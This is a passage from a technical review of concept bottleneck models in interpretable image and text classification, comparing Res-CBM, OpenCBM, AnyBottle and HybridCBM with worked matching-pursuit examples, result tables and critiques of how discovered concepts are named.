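Res-CBM comes within 0.6 points of the linear probe on CIFAR-10 and about two points on CIFAR-100, where it also needs fewer than half as many concepts as Label-free CBM. Its one-point lead over the hybrid post-hoc model is less meaningful, because training details could also explain a difference of that size. The hybrid model's direct link could in principle let it match the linear probe, but it falls three points short on CIFAR-100 because of how it was trained.

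The CIFAR figures also leave out the base bank's accuracy before discovery, so they don't show how much the 10 or 15 new concepts contributed. A comparison on six other tasks does show the effect of adding concepts. Five of the tasks come from LAD, a dataset of images with attribute labels, and the sixth is CUB. Shang and colleagues added 30 concepts for each task.

| Task | Base bank | After discovery | Original bottleneck with attribute labels | Linear probe |
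|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD-A, animals | 78.97 | 89.79 | 89.64 | 94.32 |
| LAD-E, electronics | 77.09 | 80.45 | 78.26 | 86.61 |
| LAD-F, fruit | 43.56 | 66.24 | 55.35 | 73.93 |
| LAD-H, hairstyles | 14.29 | 38.62 | 33.88 | 49.24 |
| LAD-V, vehicles | 75.48 | 83.01 | 79.07 | 86.71 |
| CUB, birds | 59.87 | 62.43 | 65.13 | 72.14 |

On all five LAD tasks, the enlarged bank beats a bottleneck trained on human attribute labels, although Res-CBM uses no such labels. Some of the gain may come from longer training. The first pass continues to train Ψ_c through all 30 rounds, so the model has had much more training after discovery than before it. Training the base bank for just as long without new vectors would show how much this matters.

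Birds gained the least, 2.6 points from 30 concepts. Shang and colleagues say that building candidate banks for fine-grained datasets is an open problem, and they suggest a specialised bank for each subject. They saw the same weakness on fine-grained datasets when they varied the amount of training data. With one to eight labelled images per class, Res-CBM beat the linear probe on common objects, which they credit to the human knowledge in the concepts. On fine-grained datasets, especially birds and flowers, the linear probe did better unless data were extremely scarce.

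A longer list of single words may not solve this. Many birds differ in where a colour or pattern appears on the body. A birder can recognise a waterthrush partly by the pale stripe above its eye, but "pale", "stripe" and "eye" are scored separately for the whole photograph. A linear layer adds these scores, so a bird with a pale belly and a striped breast can reach the same total. The attribute labels in CUB tie colours and patterns to body parts, which may be one reason the original bottleneck keeps its lead on that dataset.

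Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) retested Res-CBM in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*. With the same version of CLIP, it scored 87.6% on CIFAR-10, close to the original result. On CIFAR-100 it scored 65.7%, below both the linear probe (69.8%) and Label-free CBM (68.8%), which it had narrowly beaten in the earlier table. Of the 11 datasets, it fell furthest behind the linear probe on CUB (59.1% compared with 67.4%), followed by photographs of textures (64.4% compared with 71.8%). Zhao and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and settings that suit one implementation may not suit another. Still, their results support the limit that Shang and colleagues report for birds, and suggest that it extends to textures.

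Shang and colleagues also propose concept utilization efficiency, a measure of economy equal to accuracy times 10,000 divided by the total number of letters in the concept names. On CIFAR-100, Res-CBM scores 2.54 and Label-free CBM 0.63, mainly because Res-CBM has fewer concepts, with shorter names. On CIFAR-10, they score 5.09 and 5.06, and the ConceptNet model scores 5.11 despite being over six points less accurate. Zhao and colleagues object that the measure has no clear upper limit and depends on how the text is formatted.

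### "Nectar" and "rough"

Shang and colleagues illustrate the discovered concepts with two pairs of classes that the model confused when it used only the base bank. Dragonflies and honeybees shared their strongest concepts, as did peaches and hawthorn fruit. The loop added "nectar", which helped with the insects, and "rough", which helped with the fruit. They explain that honeybees gather nectar from flowers and that hawthorns have a rougher surface than peaches. With these concepts added, the model correctly classified the photographs it had misclassified before.

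"Rough" describes something a camera can record, but nectar is rarely visible in a photograph. A high "nectar" score must therefore come from something that goes with nectar, perhaps a flower or the bee. Photographs of a dragonfly on a flower and a honeybee on a bare wall would help show which. If the bee on the wall scores high, "nectar" is a second name for the honeybee class, and a user who set the score to zero because no nectar was visible would remove evidence for the correct class. If the dragonfly scores high, "flower" would be a plainer name.

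Words for invisible properties also appear in related work. Shang and colleagues' example of a missing concept is "Internet", which would separate computers from televisions. A search in *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) returned "melodious song" for a bird, the yellow-breasted chat. People write captions about what they know as well as what they see, so CLIP's vectors for such words may still help a classifier. But the word is then only associated with what the image shows, and a reader could easily mistake it for a description of the image.

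### The gap between a vector and its nearest word

Even a well-chosen word may not describe the new vector fully. The similarity loss pulls v towards words without requiring it to equal any of them, and with M = 5 the loss is lower between words than at a word. Suppose v has five neighbouring words, and any two of them have a cosine of 0.8. If v equals one of the words, its average cosine with the five is (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5 = 0.84, so the loss is 0.16. If v points in their average direction, its cosine with each is √0.84 ≈ 0.92, so the loss is about 0.08. All five words are then equally near v, so closeness gives no basis for choosing one as its name. Shang and colleagues write in the supplement that the cross-entropy decides which of the M words v converges to. The cross-entropy can draw v closer to one of them, but nothing in the loss requires v to equal that word.

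A fairly small angle can matter a good deal. Suppose that the cosine between v and its nearest word w is 0.9. Then

v = 0.9·w + 0.44·e

where e is a direction at right angles to w, and the score of a photograph is 0.9·(w·f) + 0.44·(e·f). If photographs vary twice as much along e as along w, and the two variations are uncorrelated, e accounts for 48% of the variance of the score. The correlation between the score and the word's own score is then only 0.72. In the bird model, w could be "water" and e could be a mixture of lighting and tail shape. The display would show the label "water" for a score that is about half something else. This is leakage, and the cross-entropy encourages it, because any direction e that separates the classes lowers the label error.

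One remedy is to replace the learned vector v with the text vector of its nearest word, retrain the final layer and report the resulting accuracy. Neither the paper nor its supplement describes this step or reports an accuracy after it. The efficiency measure uses both accuracy and the number of letters in the words, but if the vectors were not replaced, that accuracy was measured with the learned vectors rather than the words.

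The test of α suggests that Shang and colleagues may have replaced each learned vector with its nearest word after all. Lowering α leaves v freer to follow the labels, so a model that keeps v should lose little accuracy and might gain some. Shang and colleagues found lower accuracy, and compared the result to choosing concepts at random. Replacing the vectors with words would explain this, since a vector that resembles no word has an almost arbitrary nearest neighbour. But poor training could also have caused the drop. The paper links to its code, so other researchers could easily settle the question by making the swap themselves. Hairstyles would be a good first test, because adding 30 concepts raised accuracy there from 14% to 39%. Such a large gain means that either the base bank had almost no useful words for hair, or the new vectors contain much more information than their names.

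#### Evidence from prompts for language models

Experiments on language models show how much a useful vector's function can differ from the meaning of its nearest word. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) studied continuous prompts, which are sequences of learned vectors placed before a text to make a fixed language model perform a task. One can read such a prompt by replacing each vector with the nearest word in the model's vocabulary. Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts with two loss terms, one for accuracy on the task and one for closeness to a text chosen in advance. This loss is similar in structure to the one in Res-CBM, but they deliberately chose texts unrelated to the task, using 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences.

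The prompts worked almost as well as unconstrained ones. When the model had to judge whether film reviews were positive, average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.9%, and the nearest words matched the irrelevant text with a score of 98 out of 100. Across five tasks, accuracy usually fell by 2% or less in relative terms. Someone who read these prompts by their nearest words would have found, for example, the instructions for a different task.

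In Res-CBM, a vector has fewer ways to be accurate while closely matching an irrelevant word. Its scores enter a linear layer, whereas a prompt passes through a deep network that can react strongly to small changes. The labels also help to choose the words in Res-CBM, while the prompts were trained to match irrelevant text. And Khashabi and colleagues found that prompts of only four vectors could not both match the chosen text closely and stay accurate, which suggests that the effect depends on having many vectors to adjust. Their result doesn't show that "nectar" is a wrong name, but it does show that high accuracy and a close match to a word are not enough to confirm a name, because both can occur when the word is irrelevant.

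#### Measuring accuracy on the words

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already made this replacement part of a similar method in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*. They start without a base bank and learn K vectors at once by training them to classify images. They then replace each vector with the nearest unused phrase from a pool written by GPT-3 and train a new linear classifier on the phrases' scores, so the accuracy they report is for the phrases rather than the learned vectors.

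They also tested ways of keeping the learned vectors near the phrases during training. One adds a cosine term, averaged over the whole pool. Another adds the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a vector would be among the phrase vectors, given their average and their spread in each direction. The table gives percent accuracy on CUB after the replacement.

| How the phrases were chosen | 8 phrases | 16 phrases | 32 phrases |
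|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled evenly from the pool | 7.0 | 26.0 | 40.6 |
| Learned, label loss only | 31.7 | 48.6 | 55.9 |
| Learned, with cosine term | 29.0 | 47.4 | 58.3 |
| Learned, with Mahalanobis distance | 30.8 | 47.9 | 60.3 |

The learned vectors helped in choosing phrases. With 32 phrases, even the weakest learned version beat the sampled phrases by 15 points. Pulling the vectors towards language made little difference with 8 or 16 vectors but added over four points with 32. This supports the general idea behind the similarity loss in Res-CBM, though it doesn't show how much accuracy Res-CBM would keep after a replacement.

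For comparison, Yan and colleagues also trained a network that passes the features through K free directions with no words attached. The phrases were competitive with this network when K was large, but a gap remained, which a stronger version of CLIP could narrow. Running Res-CBM once with the learned vectors and once with the words would measure the same gap for the new concepts alone. The comparison should also include random words, because Yan and colleagues found that 512 of them classified birds as well as 512 phrases from GPT-3, although 64 random words did far worse. Adding 30 random candidates to the CUB base bank would show how many of the 2.6 points depend on the choice of words.

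### Whether the loop translates the residual

Shang and colleagues describe the loop as translating the residual vectors into concepts. Marcou and colleagues write more cautiously that the method attempts to associate the residual directions with concepts. The equations support the more cautious wording, because the new vector starts from the average of the base bank rather than from the residual vector it replaces, and no loss term compares the two.

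In the published equations, the residual vectors have no influence on the new vector v. The pass that trains v includes the named concepts but not the residual vectors U, so v is guided by the error that the concepts leave behind. The other pass includes U but holds v fixed. Replacing the trained residual vectors with random numbers before starting the loop would therefore produce the same new vectors, apart from the effects of chance in training. Only the number of residual vectors would matter, because it sets the number of rounds.

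The code may differ from the equations here. Shang and colleagues say a small α is enough because the residual vectors have already made the cross-entropy small, but in the equations, the cross-entropy that trains v does not include the residual vectors. If the code does include them, v would learn only what the remaining residual vectors miss, and so would come closer to replacing the deleted one.

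They start from the average of the bank because word vectors occupy a characteristic part of CLIP's space, and a vector that begins there converges faster. They average the base bank, not the candidate bank, so that v does not begin very close to one candidate and settle there at once. A more literal translation would start v at the deleted vector, keep its class weights and slowly strengthen the pull towards words. This would show how much accuracy is lost between the vector and the word. But each residual vector is an arbitrary mixture, so it might lie far from any word even when the set as a whole represents water and dense leaves.

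The equations could also let v take the name of a known concept. The candidate bank includes the base bank, and the similarity loss covers all the candidates, so v can satisfy the loss by moving close to a word already on the list. An exact copy of "wing" would not reduce the label error, but a vector near "wing" with an extra component for water could. The list would then contain "wing" twice, and water would stay unnamed. Removing the base words from the similarity loss would be a simple precaution, although it would not exclude synonyms.

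Shang and colleagues list the loop's running time as a limitation. On CUB, the loop trains 30 vectors in turn, and each round also updates the classifiers and the remaining residual vectors. Training in turn discourages each new vector from repeating earlier ones, because it learns from the errors that remain after they have joined the bank. Yan and colleagues avoid the repeated rounds by learning all their vectors together and allowing each phrase to appear only once. Shang and colleagues leave parallel discovery and a faster way to compute the similarities to future work.

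## Can missing concepts be found by searching for what explains the remainder?

Choosing new concepts from a bank of phrases avoids the gap between a learned vector and its nearest word. The usual method is matching pursuit, a greedy algorithm that repeatedly picks the candidate that best explains the current remainder. OpenCBM (2024) applies this idea to the weights of a trained classifier. AnyBottle (October 2026) applies it to a classifier's outputs, with sparse autoencoder directions as candidates instead of phrases.

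### How matching pursuit works

Let r be the remainder, and let the candidates t₁, t₂, … be vectors of length one. Each round has three steps:

1. Take the dot product of r with every candidate, and pick the candidate t with the largest result, ignoring the sign.
2. Give t the weight a = t·r, which is the best weight for one vector on its own.
3. Subtract a·t from r.

The squared length of r falls by a² each round. The search ends when r is short enough or after a fixed number of picks.

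The subtraction distinguishes matching pursuit from a simple list of the nearest phrases. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vector that represents a red apple. Its nearest phrase may be "apple" or "red", but either one alone is incomplete. After the search subtracts "apple", mostly redness is left, so "red" becomes the best match.

A bank of 2,000 phrases contains about 265 trillion different sets of five, too many to test. A greedy search picks one phrase at a time, so five rounds need only about 10,000 comparisons, but an early pick may turn out to be a poor one.

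A refinement called orthogonal matching pursuit refits the weights of all the chosen vectors after each pick. *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit for Text Classification* (2018) explains that the new remainder is then at right angles to every vector chosen so far, not just the latest one.

#### A worked example

Suppose images have only three features, and a classifier's weights for one bird species are (0.8, 0.5, 0.3). The concept list contains one concept, with vector (1, 0, 0). Its best weight is 0.8, which leaves the remainder (0, 0.5, 0.3), with a squared length of 0.34.

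The candidate bank holds two phrases, A = (0, 1, 0) and B = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The remainder has a cosine of 0.86 with A and 0.93 with B, so B enters first. Its weight is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.54, which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.176, −0.132) and lowers the squared remainder to 0.048. A enters next with a weight of 0.176, which lowers the squared remainder to 0.017. Refitting both weights together instead gives 0.275 for A and 0.375 for B, and leaves no remainder.

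| Procedure | Weight of A | Weight of B | Squared remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| B first, no refitting | 0.176 | 0.54 | 0.017 |
| A first, no refitting | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.032 |
| Either order, with refitting | 0.275 | 0.375 | 0 |

In a concept bottleneck model, people read these weights as the importance of each concept. Without refitting, B looks three times as important as A if B enters first and half as important if B enters second, even though the classifier and the two phrases are the same. Refitting removes the effect of order on the weights, although order still affects which phrases enter.

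A perfect fit doesn't show that the phrases are the right ones. If the bank also held a phrase E = (0, 0, 1), then A and E with weights 0.5 and 0.3 would also reproduce the remainder exactly. The search would never return that pair, because it always selects B first.

### OpenCBM: rewriting a classifier's weights in words

*Explain via Any Concept*, by Tan, Zhou and Chen, introduced OpenCBM so that users could explain a finished classifier with any concepts they liked. The method trains its own image network instead of using CLIP's. One loss term rewards correct labels. Another pulls each photograph's features towards the average CLIP image vector of its class, which is meant to make CLIP's phrase vectors meaningful in the new network's feature space.

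After training, each class c has a weight vector v_c. The user supplies k phrases with CLIP vectors t₁ to t_k, and OpenCBM finds the weights α that minimise

Σ_c ‖v_c − Σᵢ α_ci·tᵢ‖²

The remainder for class c is the part that the phrases fail to reproduce:

R_c = v_c − Σᵢ α_ci·tᵢ

To find missing concepts, OpenCBM then runs this loop for a class:

1. Compute the absolute cosine between R_c and every phrase in the candidate bank.
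2. Take the phrase with the largest value and fit a single weight for it.
3. Subtract the weighted phrase from R_c, and delete the phrase from the bank.
4. Stop when ‖R_c‖² is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, or when the bank is empty.

Because the search uses the absolute value of the cosine, it can select a phrase that points away from the remainder, which then enters with a negative weight. This is often reasonable. For example, "found near water" could enter the ovenbird's list this way, since water in the picture is evidence against an ovenbird. But a reader who sees only the phrases, without their weights, might think that each one describes the bird.

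The loop fits only the newest weight, as in the first two rows of the table. Ordinary matching pursuit can return to a phrase and correct its weight. In the example, its next step would pick B again with a weight of −0.106, and further steps would move both weights towards their refitted values. OpenCBM can't do this because it deletes each phrase after use.

The weights of the user's own concepts can also be misleading. Suppose the only candidate is C = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which overlaps with the known concept. The loop gives C a weight of 0.4 and leaves the known concept at 0.8. Refitting would give C a weight of 0.625 and lower the known concept to 0.425, about half its former weight. Tan and colleagues let users rerun the least-squares fit on the enlarged list, and they show how existing weights change when new phrases are added.

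Overlap can also affect which phrase is chosen. C's cosine with the remainder is only 0.69, compared with 0.86 for A, but the part of C that the known concept doesn't cover points in the same direction as A. Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal (2023), in *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*, study a version that corrects for this overlap before ranking the candidates. It performed almost identically to the standard version on random vectors, but they note that other researchers have found it better when the candidates are strongly correlated, as they would be in a phrase bank full of near-synonyms.

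#### What the accuracy figure measures

OpenCBM reached 83.3% on CUB. An ordinary network of the same type (ResNet-18) reached 79.9%, a linear probe on CLIP's features 75.5%, and the best earlier concept bottleneck in the comparison 74.3%. It is unusual for a concept-based model to beat its black-box counterpart, but the figure probably describes the trained classifier before anyone rewrites it in words. The formula that Tan and colleagues give for the model's full performance is

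f·v_c = Σᵢ α_ci·(f·tᵢ) + f·R_c

The last term links the features directly to the output, so the model is a hybrid and its prediction doesn't depend on which phrases the user supplies. The gain over ResNet-18 comes from training towards CLIP's class averages. When the training pulled less strongly towards those averages, accuracy was 81.8%. Accuracy from the phrases alone depends on the number of phrases.

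A more relevant test checked whether phrase vectors correspond to anything the trained classifier uses. Tan and colleagues subtracted the direction of each bird's name from the weights of every class, one name at a time. On average, about 174 of the 200 species lost accuracy when their own name was removed, so the alignment works for most classes. However, a species name is an easier case than a phrase such as "streaked breast", because the training pulled features towards one average per species.

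The search also doesn't use any photographs, so it treats all directions of the remainder as equally important, even those along which the photographs hardly differ. In the worked example, suppose the third feature is nearly constant across the dataset. A alone would then reproduce the differences between predictions, but the search would still pick B first and then need A as well.

### "Tree" and "melodious song"

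To test discovery, Tan and colleagues started from the concept list of Label-free CBM and searched two banks of candidate phrases. The first was LaBo's phrase list, and the second held 2,000 phrases they got by asking a language model for the ten most important features of each bird. For the yellow-breasted chat, the first few phrases included "tree" from the first bank and "melodious song" from the second.

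They found it interesting that the search had turned to habitat and properties that no photograph can show. They think the model uses more diverse concepts when the visual phrases do not reproduce the weights accurately enough, and they suggest that this could inspire experts to discover new knowledge.

The alternative explanation is that a phrase can fit the remainder well without naming anything the classifier detects, because the search compares vectors and doesn't check whether a property is visible. It selects "melodious song" if that phrase's vector has the largest absolute cosine with the remainder. This could happen because CLIP learned the phrase from captions of songbirds, or because the vector happens to cancel an error left by the earlier phrases. "Tree" is more plausible, since trees do appear in bird photographs, but the case study gives the phrases without their weights, so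 trees might count for or against the chat.

Related work supports the alternative. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the search to write each photograph's CLIP vector as a weighted sum of phrase vectors. For a tiger, "black and white striped fur" received a positive weight, while "salty flavor" and "witch" received negative ones. They interpret a negative weight as a sign that the concept is absent from the picture. But almost every concept is absent from any given picture, so "witch" was probably selected because subtracting its vector improved the fit. For an aircraft carrier, "originated in Sussex, England" received a large weight, but the classifier they trained on these weights almost ignored that phrase. OpenCBM has no later classifier to filter out such phrases, because the weights from its search are final.

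Gentile and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms. They use the search to describe directions inside CLIP's image network, and object that the standard rule selects phrases only by reconstruction error, so the phrases may not make sense together. Their version allows only positive weights and gives each candidate a bonus for its average similarity to the phrases already chosen. It describes one direction as "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", which is easy to understand. But the bonus would also have a drawback in a search for missing concepts. If the list already described wings and beaks, the bonus would favour more phrases about plumage over "found near water", which is the kind of concept such a list is most likely to lack.

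Tests in which the right concepts are known also show the standard search making mistakes. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, arranged classes in a tree, so that the correct description of a cat is the path from "animal" through "mammal" to "cat". Standard orthogonal matching pursuit can pick "animal" and "vehicle" for the same picture. A search that only moved from each concept to its children recovered more of the true path and added fewer wrong concepts, on artificial data and on three image datasets. On CIFAR-100 and on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished classes, the two searches had similar classification accuracy. A classifier can therefore do well on concepts that are partly wrong. (The candidates in this experiment were averages and differences of image features rather than phrases, so the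 error rate for a phrase bank may differ.)

The chat is also a single example. OpenCBM can subtract "tree" from the classifier's weights, so a simple first test of the two readings would be to check whether this reduces accuracy more for chats photographed among trees than for chats on bare ground.

### AnyBottle: searching where a teacher and a student disagree

*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) addresses several of these problems by measuring the remainder on actual images and texts. The method needs a fixed network that turns an input into features, a black-box classifier (the teacher) that uses those features, and a large pool of candidate concepts. A linear classifier, the student, takes only the concepts selected so far as input. Each round adds a concept that helps the student reproduce the teacher's outputs.

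The fixed image network is a variant of CLIP that gives a separate vector for each small patch of the image. The teacher is a small neural network with one hidden layer. The pool comes from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 directions, trained on patches from a general image collection. A direction's score for an image is its highest activation on any patch, so a small area of water is enough for a high water score.

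Stammer and colleagues usually adjust the autoencoder to the task before the search. They feed its rebuilt features to the teacher and train the autoencoder to keep the teacher's predictions close to its predictions from the original features. This encourages the autoencoder to keep the details the teacher uses.

#### One round of the search

Let Y be the table of the teacher's outputs, with one row per image and one column per class, and let C_S hold the scores of the selected concepts. Each round goes as follows:

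1. Fit Y as well as possible from C_S and a constant, by least squares. The remainder R is the part of Y that this fit misses.
2. Find the 200 images with the largest remainders.
3. In each of these images, find the patches that influence the teacher but not the student. For the teacher, this uses the gradient of the correct class's output. For the student, it uses each concept's weight times its activation, assigned to the patch where the concept is most active.
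4. List the directions that are most active on these blind spots. Discard any that appear in fewer than three images, and shortlist 30 that are strongly active in many of them.
5. Score each shortlisted direction j, and add the one with the highest score.
6. Retrain the student on the enlarged set.

The score is

s_j = ‖c_jᵀ·R‖ / ‖c_j‖

where c_j lists direction j's scores across all images. The top of the fraction measures how well these scores line up with the remainder in each class, and the bottom prevents a direction from winning merely because its numbers are large. The squared score equals the drop in the squared remainder if direction j joins with its own best weights and nothing else changes. This is the matching pursuit rule, applied to all classes at once.

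Suppose the student cannot distinguish waterthrushes from ovenbirds. For two photographs of waterthrushes followed by two of ovenbirds, the remainder is (1, 1, −1, −1) for the waterthrush class and (−1, −1, 1, 1) for the ovenbird class.

| What the direction responds to | Scores on the four photographs | s_j |
|---|---|---|
| Rippled water | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 |
| Dead leaves | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 2.00 |
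| A wet rock in one picture | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.41 |
| Green tones, stronger by the stream | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0.55 |
| Brown feathers | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 |

Water and leaves score the same because evidence for one bird is evidence against the other. Brown feathers score zero because the constant in step 1 already accounts for anything equal in all the pictures. The green direction scores poorly, although it separates the two birds perfectly once its average is subtracted. The formula therefore favours directions that are near zero on most images. The corrected search that Chattopadhyay and colleagues study subtracts from each candidate what the constant and the selected concepts already explain. This would give water, leaves and green tones the same score.

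The search stops under any of four conditions:

- No candidate survives the filtering, or every score falls below a minimum.
- The student's accuracy on validation images comes within a set tolerance of the teacher's.
- Neither that accuracy nor the share of the teacher's variance explained has improved for a set number of rounds.
- The search reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

It then returns the set with the highest validation accuracy. A final linear classifier trains on this set with the true labels. In training, it often receives only the first few concepts discovered, so that it can stop early on easy images. The classifier needed two concepts to be 90% confident about one image of a gorilla, and 14 to be 95% confident about a difficult image of a polar bear.

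AnyBottle uses the remainder only to guide the selection of concepts, and the finished model predicts from those concepts without a residual channel. OpenCBM, by contrast, lets a user keep the unexplained weights as part of the model.

### Accuracy and concept counts

Stammer and colleagues ran tests on six image tasks. The table gives the number of concepts selected and the difference, in percentage points, between the model's accuracy and the teacher's. The two right-hand columns are from a test in which the search picked directions from the pool at random.

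| Task | Concepts | Gap to teacher | Concepts, random picks | Gap, random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, 10 varied classes | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| Dogs, 10 breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| Machines, 15 types | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
| Animals and machines, 20 classes | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| Flowers, 102 species | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| Skin lesions, 7 types | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

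The selected concepts nearly match the teacher on all six tasks. On five of them, AnyBottle uses 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear probe on all the active autoencoder directions. It also uses fewer concepts than four earlier methods, including Res-CBM, on all but one task. Because the methods use different image networks, Stammer and colleagues compare each one with its own teacher. By this measure, AnyBottle does as well as or better than the others except on skin lesions, where one earlier method does better with about ten times as many concepts.

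On the five tasks other than skin lesions, the average gap to the teacher is −0.1 points whether the concepts come from the search or are picked at random. Searching the remainder produces a shorter list on these tasks but hardly improves accuracy. Matching the teacher is therefore weak evidence that the selected concepts are the ones that were missing, since enough random directions match it too. Yan and colleagues found much the same with 512 random words. On skin lesions, the search makes a large difference at a similar number of concepts, perhaps because few directions in a pool trained on everyday pictures are useful there.

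Other versions removed one part of the search at a time. The averages over the six tasks are:

| Version | Concepts | Consistency | Gap to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full search | 145 | 0.362 | −0.4 |
| Without prefiltering of candidates | 166 | 0.345 | −0.9 |
| Also without the search for blind spots | 191 | 0.314 | −1.3 |
| Random picks | 231 | 0.272 | −2.1 |

Consistency measures how similar the image patches that most strongly activate a concept are to each other. Limiting the candidates to blind spots improves consistency on every task, so this step seems to find directions that are easier to describe. Its effect on the number of concepts varies more from task to task. For dogs, removing both steps changed the number only from 37 to 38.

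Some of the compactness comes from adjusting the autoencoder to the task, not from the search. Without that adjustment, Imagenette needs 81 concepts instead of 34, and flowers need 404 instead of 166. On skin lesions, the adjustment narrows the gap from 12.4 points to 2.2. It may also bring the directions closer to the classes themselves, because it rewards whatever preserves the teacher's predictions. A direction that detects golf balls would be very consistent, but it would explain little about why the model predicted "golf ball".

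Four of the tasks also start with one class-specific direction per class, which a separate rule selects before the search uses the remainder. For flowers, up to 102 of the 166 concepts could come from this rule. On Imagenette, where the search starts from nothing, some of the directions it adds look like real parts of objects. A direction for toothed chains helped with chainsaws in round 11, and one for small spheres helped with golf balls in round 15.

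The scores may carry more information than whether a concept is present. When Stammer and colleagues replaced them with yes-or-no values, the search needed more concepts on every task, 90 instead of 34 on Imagenette and 335 instead of 166 on flowers. Some of the extra information is legitimate, such as how much water is visible, but some could be leakage.

#### Text, and the effect of a weak teacher

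On text, the blind spots are words or parts of words. Stammer and colleagues sorted news articles by topic and sentences from medical abstracts by role, using features from the language model Gemma. With a trained teacher, 94 concepts reached 90.4% on news, the same as a linear probe on over 31,000 active directions. On medical sentences, 100 concepts reached 76.0%, compared with 73.6% for the probe.

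They also tried a teacher with no training on the task, a small language model prompted to name the category. With this teacher, the search stopped at 30 concepts and 70.5% on news, and at 23 concepts and 43.8% on medical sentences. Linear probes on the same pools reached 88.3% and 70.9%, so the pools contained many useful concepts that the search never added. The remainder measures disagreement with the teacher, so it doesn't reveal concepts that the teacher fails to use. For the same reason, the search will try to add any shortcut that the teacher relies on.

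A remainder can also persist when no concept is missing, because the teacher's hidden layer can combine concepts in ways that a linear fit cannot, as in Debot and Marra's example. The search would then be for a direction that represents the combination.

These results are new, and the code is not yet public. Stammer and colleagues say that AI tools wrote code for AnyBottle and for the methods they compared it with, and that they did not systematically test all of it. In their experiments, they built each concept list from scratch. The equations would also allow a search to start from an expert's list of concepts such as wings and beaks, which would test more directly whether the method can find what that list lacks.

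Both methods can find only concepts that are among their candidates. If no phrase in the bank describes streamside habitat, OpenCBM will approximate it with phrases about other things. AnyBottle's pool does not depend on anyone's vocabulary, but its autoencoder may still have no direction for the concept. Its directions also need names, which an automated agent proposes after the search.

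## What if no word list contains the missing concept?

A search through a phrase bank can return only phrases in that bank, so the two banks in *Explain via Any Concept* led to "tree" and "melodious song" for the same bird. The alternative is to find a pattern first and then name it.

### HybridCBM: given phrases beside learned vectors

*Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* (Liu, Zhang and Gu, 2025) describes HybridCBM, a model with two concept banks. The static bank holds the CLIP vectors of phrases. GPT-3.5 writes 500 phrases for each class, and a few are selected, either by LaBo's selection rule or at random. The dynamic bank holds the same number of vectors for each class, which start out random and are learned during training. By default, half of all the concepts are learned.

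If W holds the phrase vectors and U the learned ones, all scaled to length one, a single linear layer predicts from both sets of scores:

ŷ = Ψ([W·f, U·f])

The dynamic bank is a residual channel, although Liu and colleagues contrast this design with residual models. A linear layer on two sets of scores is the sum of two linear layers, so the formula is the same as the compact hybrid of Shang and colleagues. Because the two banks train together, what each one learns is left to chance unless extra loss terms control it. HybridCBM adds three such terms to the label loss.

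The discriminability loss ties each learned vector to a class. For an image of class k, it samples a vector u around the average of that class's learned vectors and lowers

−cos(f, u) + θ·|0.85 − cos(tₖ, u)|

where tₖ is the text vector of the class name and θ is a weight. The first part makes u score high on images of the class. The second pulls u to a cosine of 0.85 with the class name. For images of other classes, the sign is reversed, so that u scores low on them. (As printed, the reversal also covers the second part, which then pushes u away from the target of 0.85.)

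The orthogonality loss is meant to prevent duplicates. It penalises the average absolute cosine between learned vectors of the same class, and between learned vectors and the given phrases.

The alignment loss keeps the learned vectors in the part of CLIP's space where phrases lie. It uses the Sinkhorn divergence, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another and includes some smoothing to make the calculation fast.

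These aims conflict. If every learned vector of a class had a cosine of 0.85 with the class name, each would lie within 32 degrees of it, so any two would be at most 64 degrees apart and have a cosine of at least 0.44. And when the two banks are the same size, the alignment loss is lowest if the learned bank exactly copies the given one, which the orthogonality loss should prevent.

The pull towards class names is a bigger problem for finding missing concepts. A vector close to "Louisiana waterthrush" helps the classifier greatly, but it only repeats the class name. The concept "found near water" would explain something about the bird, but there is no reason to expect its vector to lie within 32 degrees of the species name's vector.

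### From a vector to a phrase

To name the learned vectors, Liu and colleagues train a small language model with the GPT-2 architecture to reverse CLIP's text encoder. Given a vector, the model writes a phrase that the encoder would turn into that vector. The supplement to *Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Models* lists three sources of training text: 566,747 captions of everyday photographs, 595,294 entries from ConceptNet and 576,944 phrases from GPT-3.5.

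This translator composes its text word by word, so it can produce a phrase that no bank contains. Its training text still influences what it writes, and two thirds of that text does not come from image captions. For a palm warbler, the learned concepts included "yellowish throat", "high-pitched in the trees" and "lays 3-5 eggs", but a photograph can show only the first. The translator also writes a phrase for any vector, even one that matches nothing a person would recognise.

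Liu and colleagues measured the quality of the names on CUB in three ways. They computed the cosine between the average concept vector of each class and the class name, asked GPT-3.5 whether each phrase fitted its class, and asked GPT-4o whether the top five phrases for an image fitted the image. The table gives these figures as percentages, and its last column gives the accuracy of the whole model with 10 concepts per class, half of them learned.

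| Concepts | Cosine with class name | Fits the class | Fits the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given phrases, selected | 19.3 | 38.3 | 48.5 | – |
| Given phrases, random | 19.2 | 30.9 | 47.3 | – |
| Learned, label loss only | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 84.60 |
| With discriminability loss | 71.9 | 30.0 | 34.8 | 84.36 |
| With orthogonality loss as well | 72.0 | 28.9 | 34.1 | 84.29 |
| With alignment loss as well | 39.8 | 32.8 | 46.2 | 84.54 |

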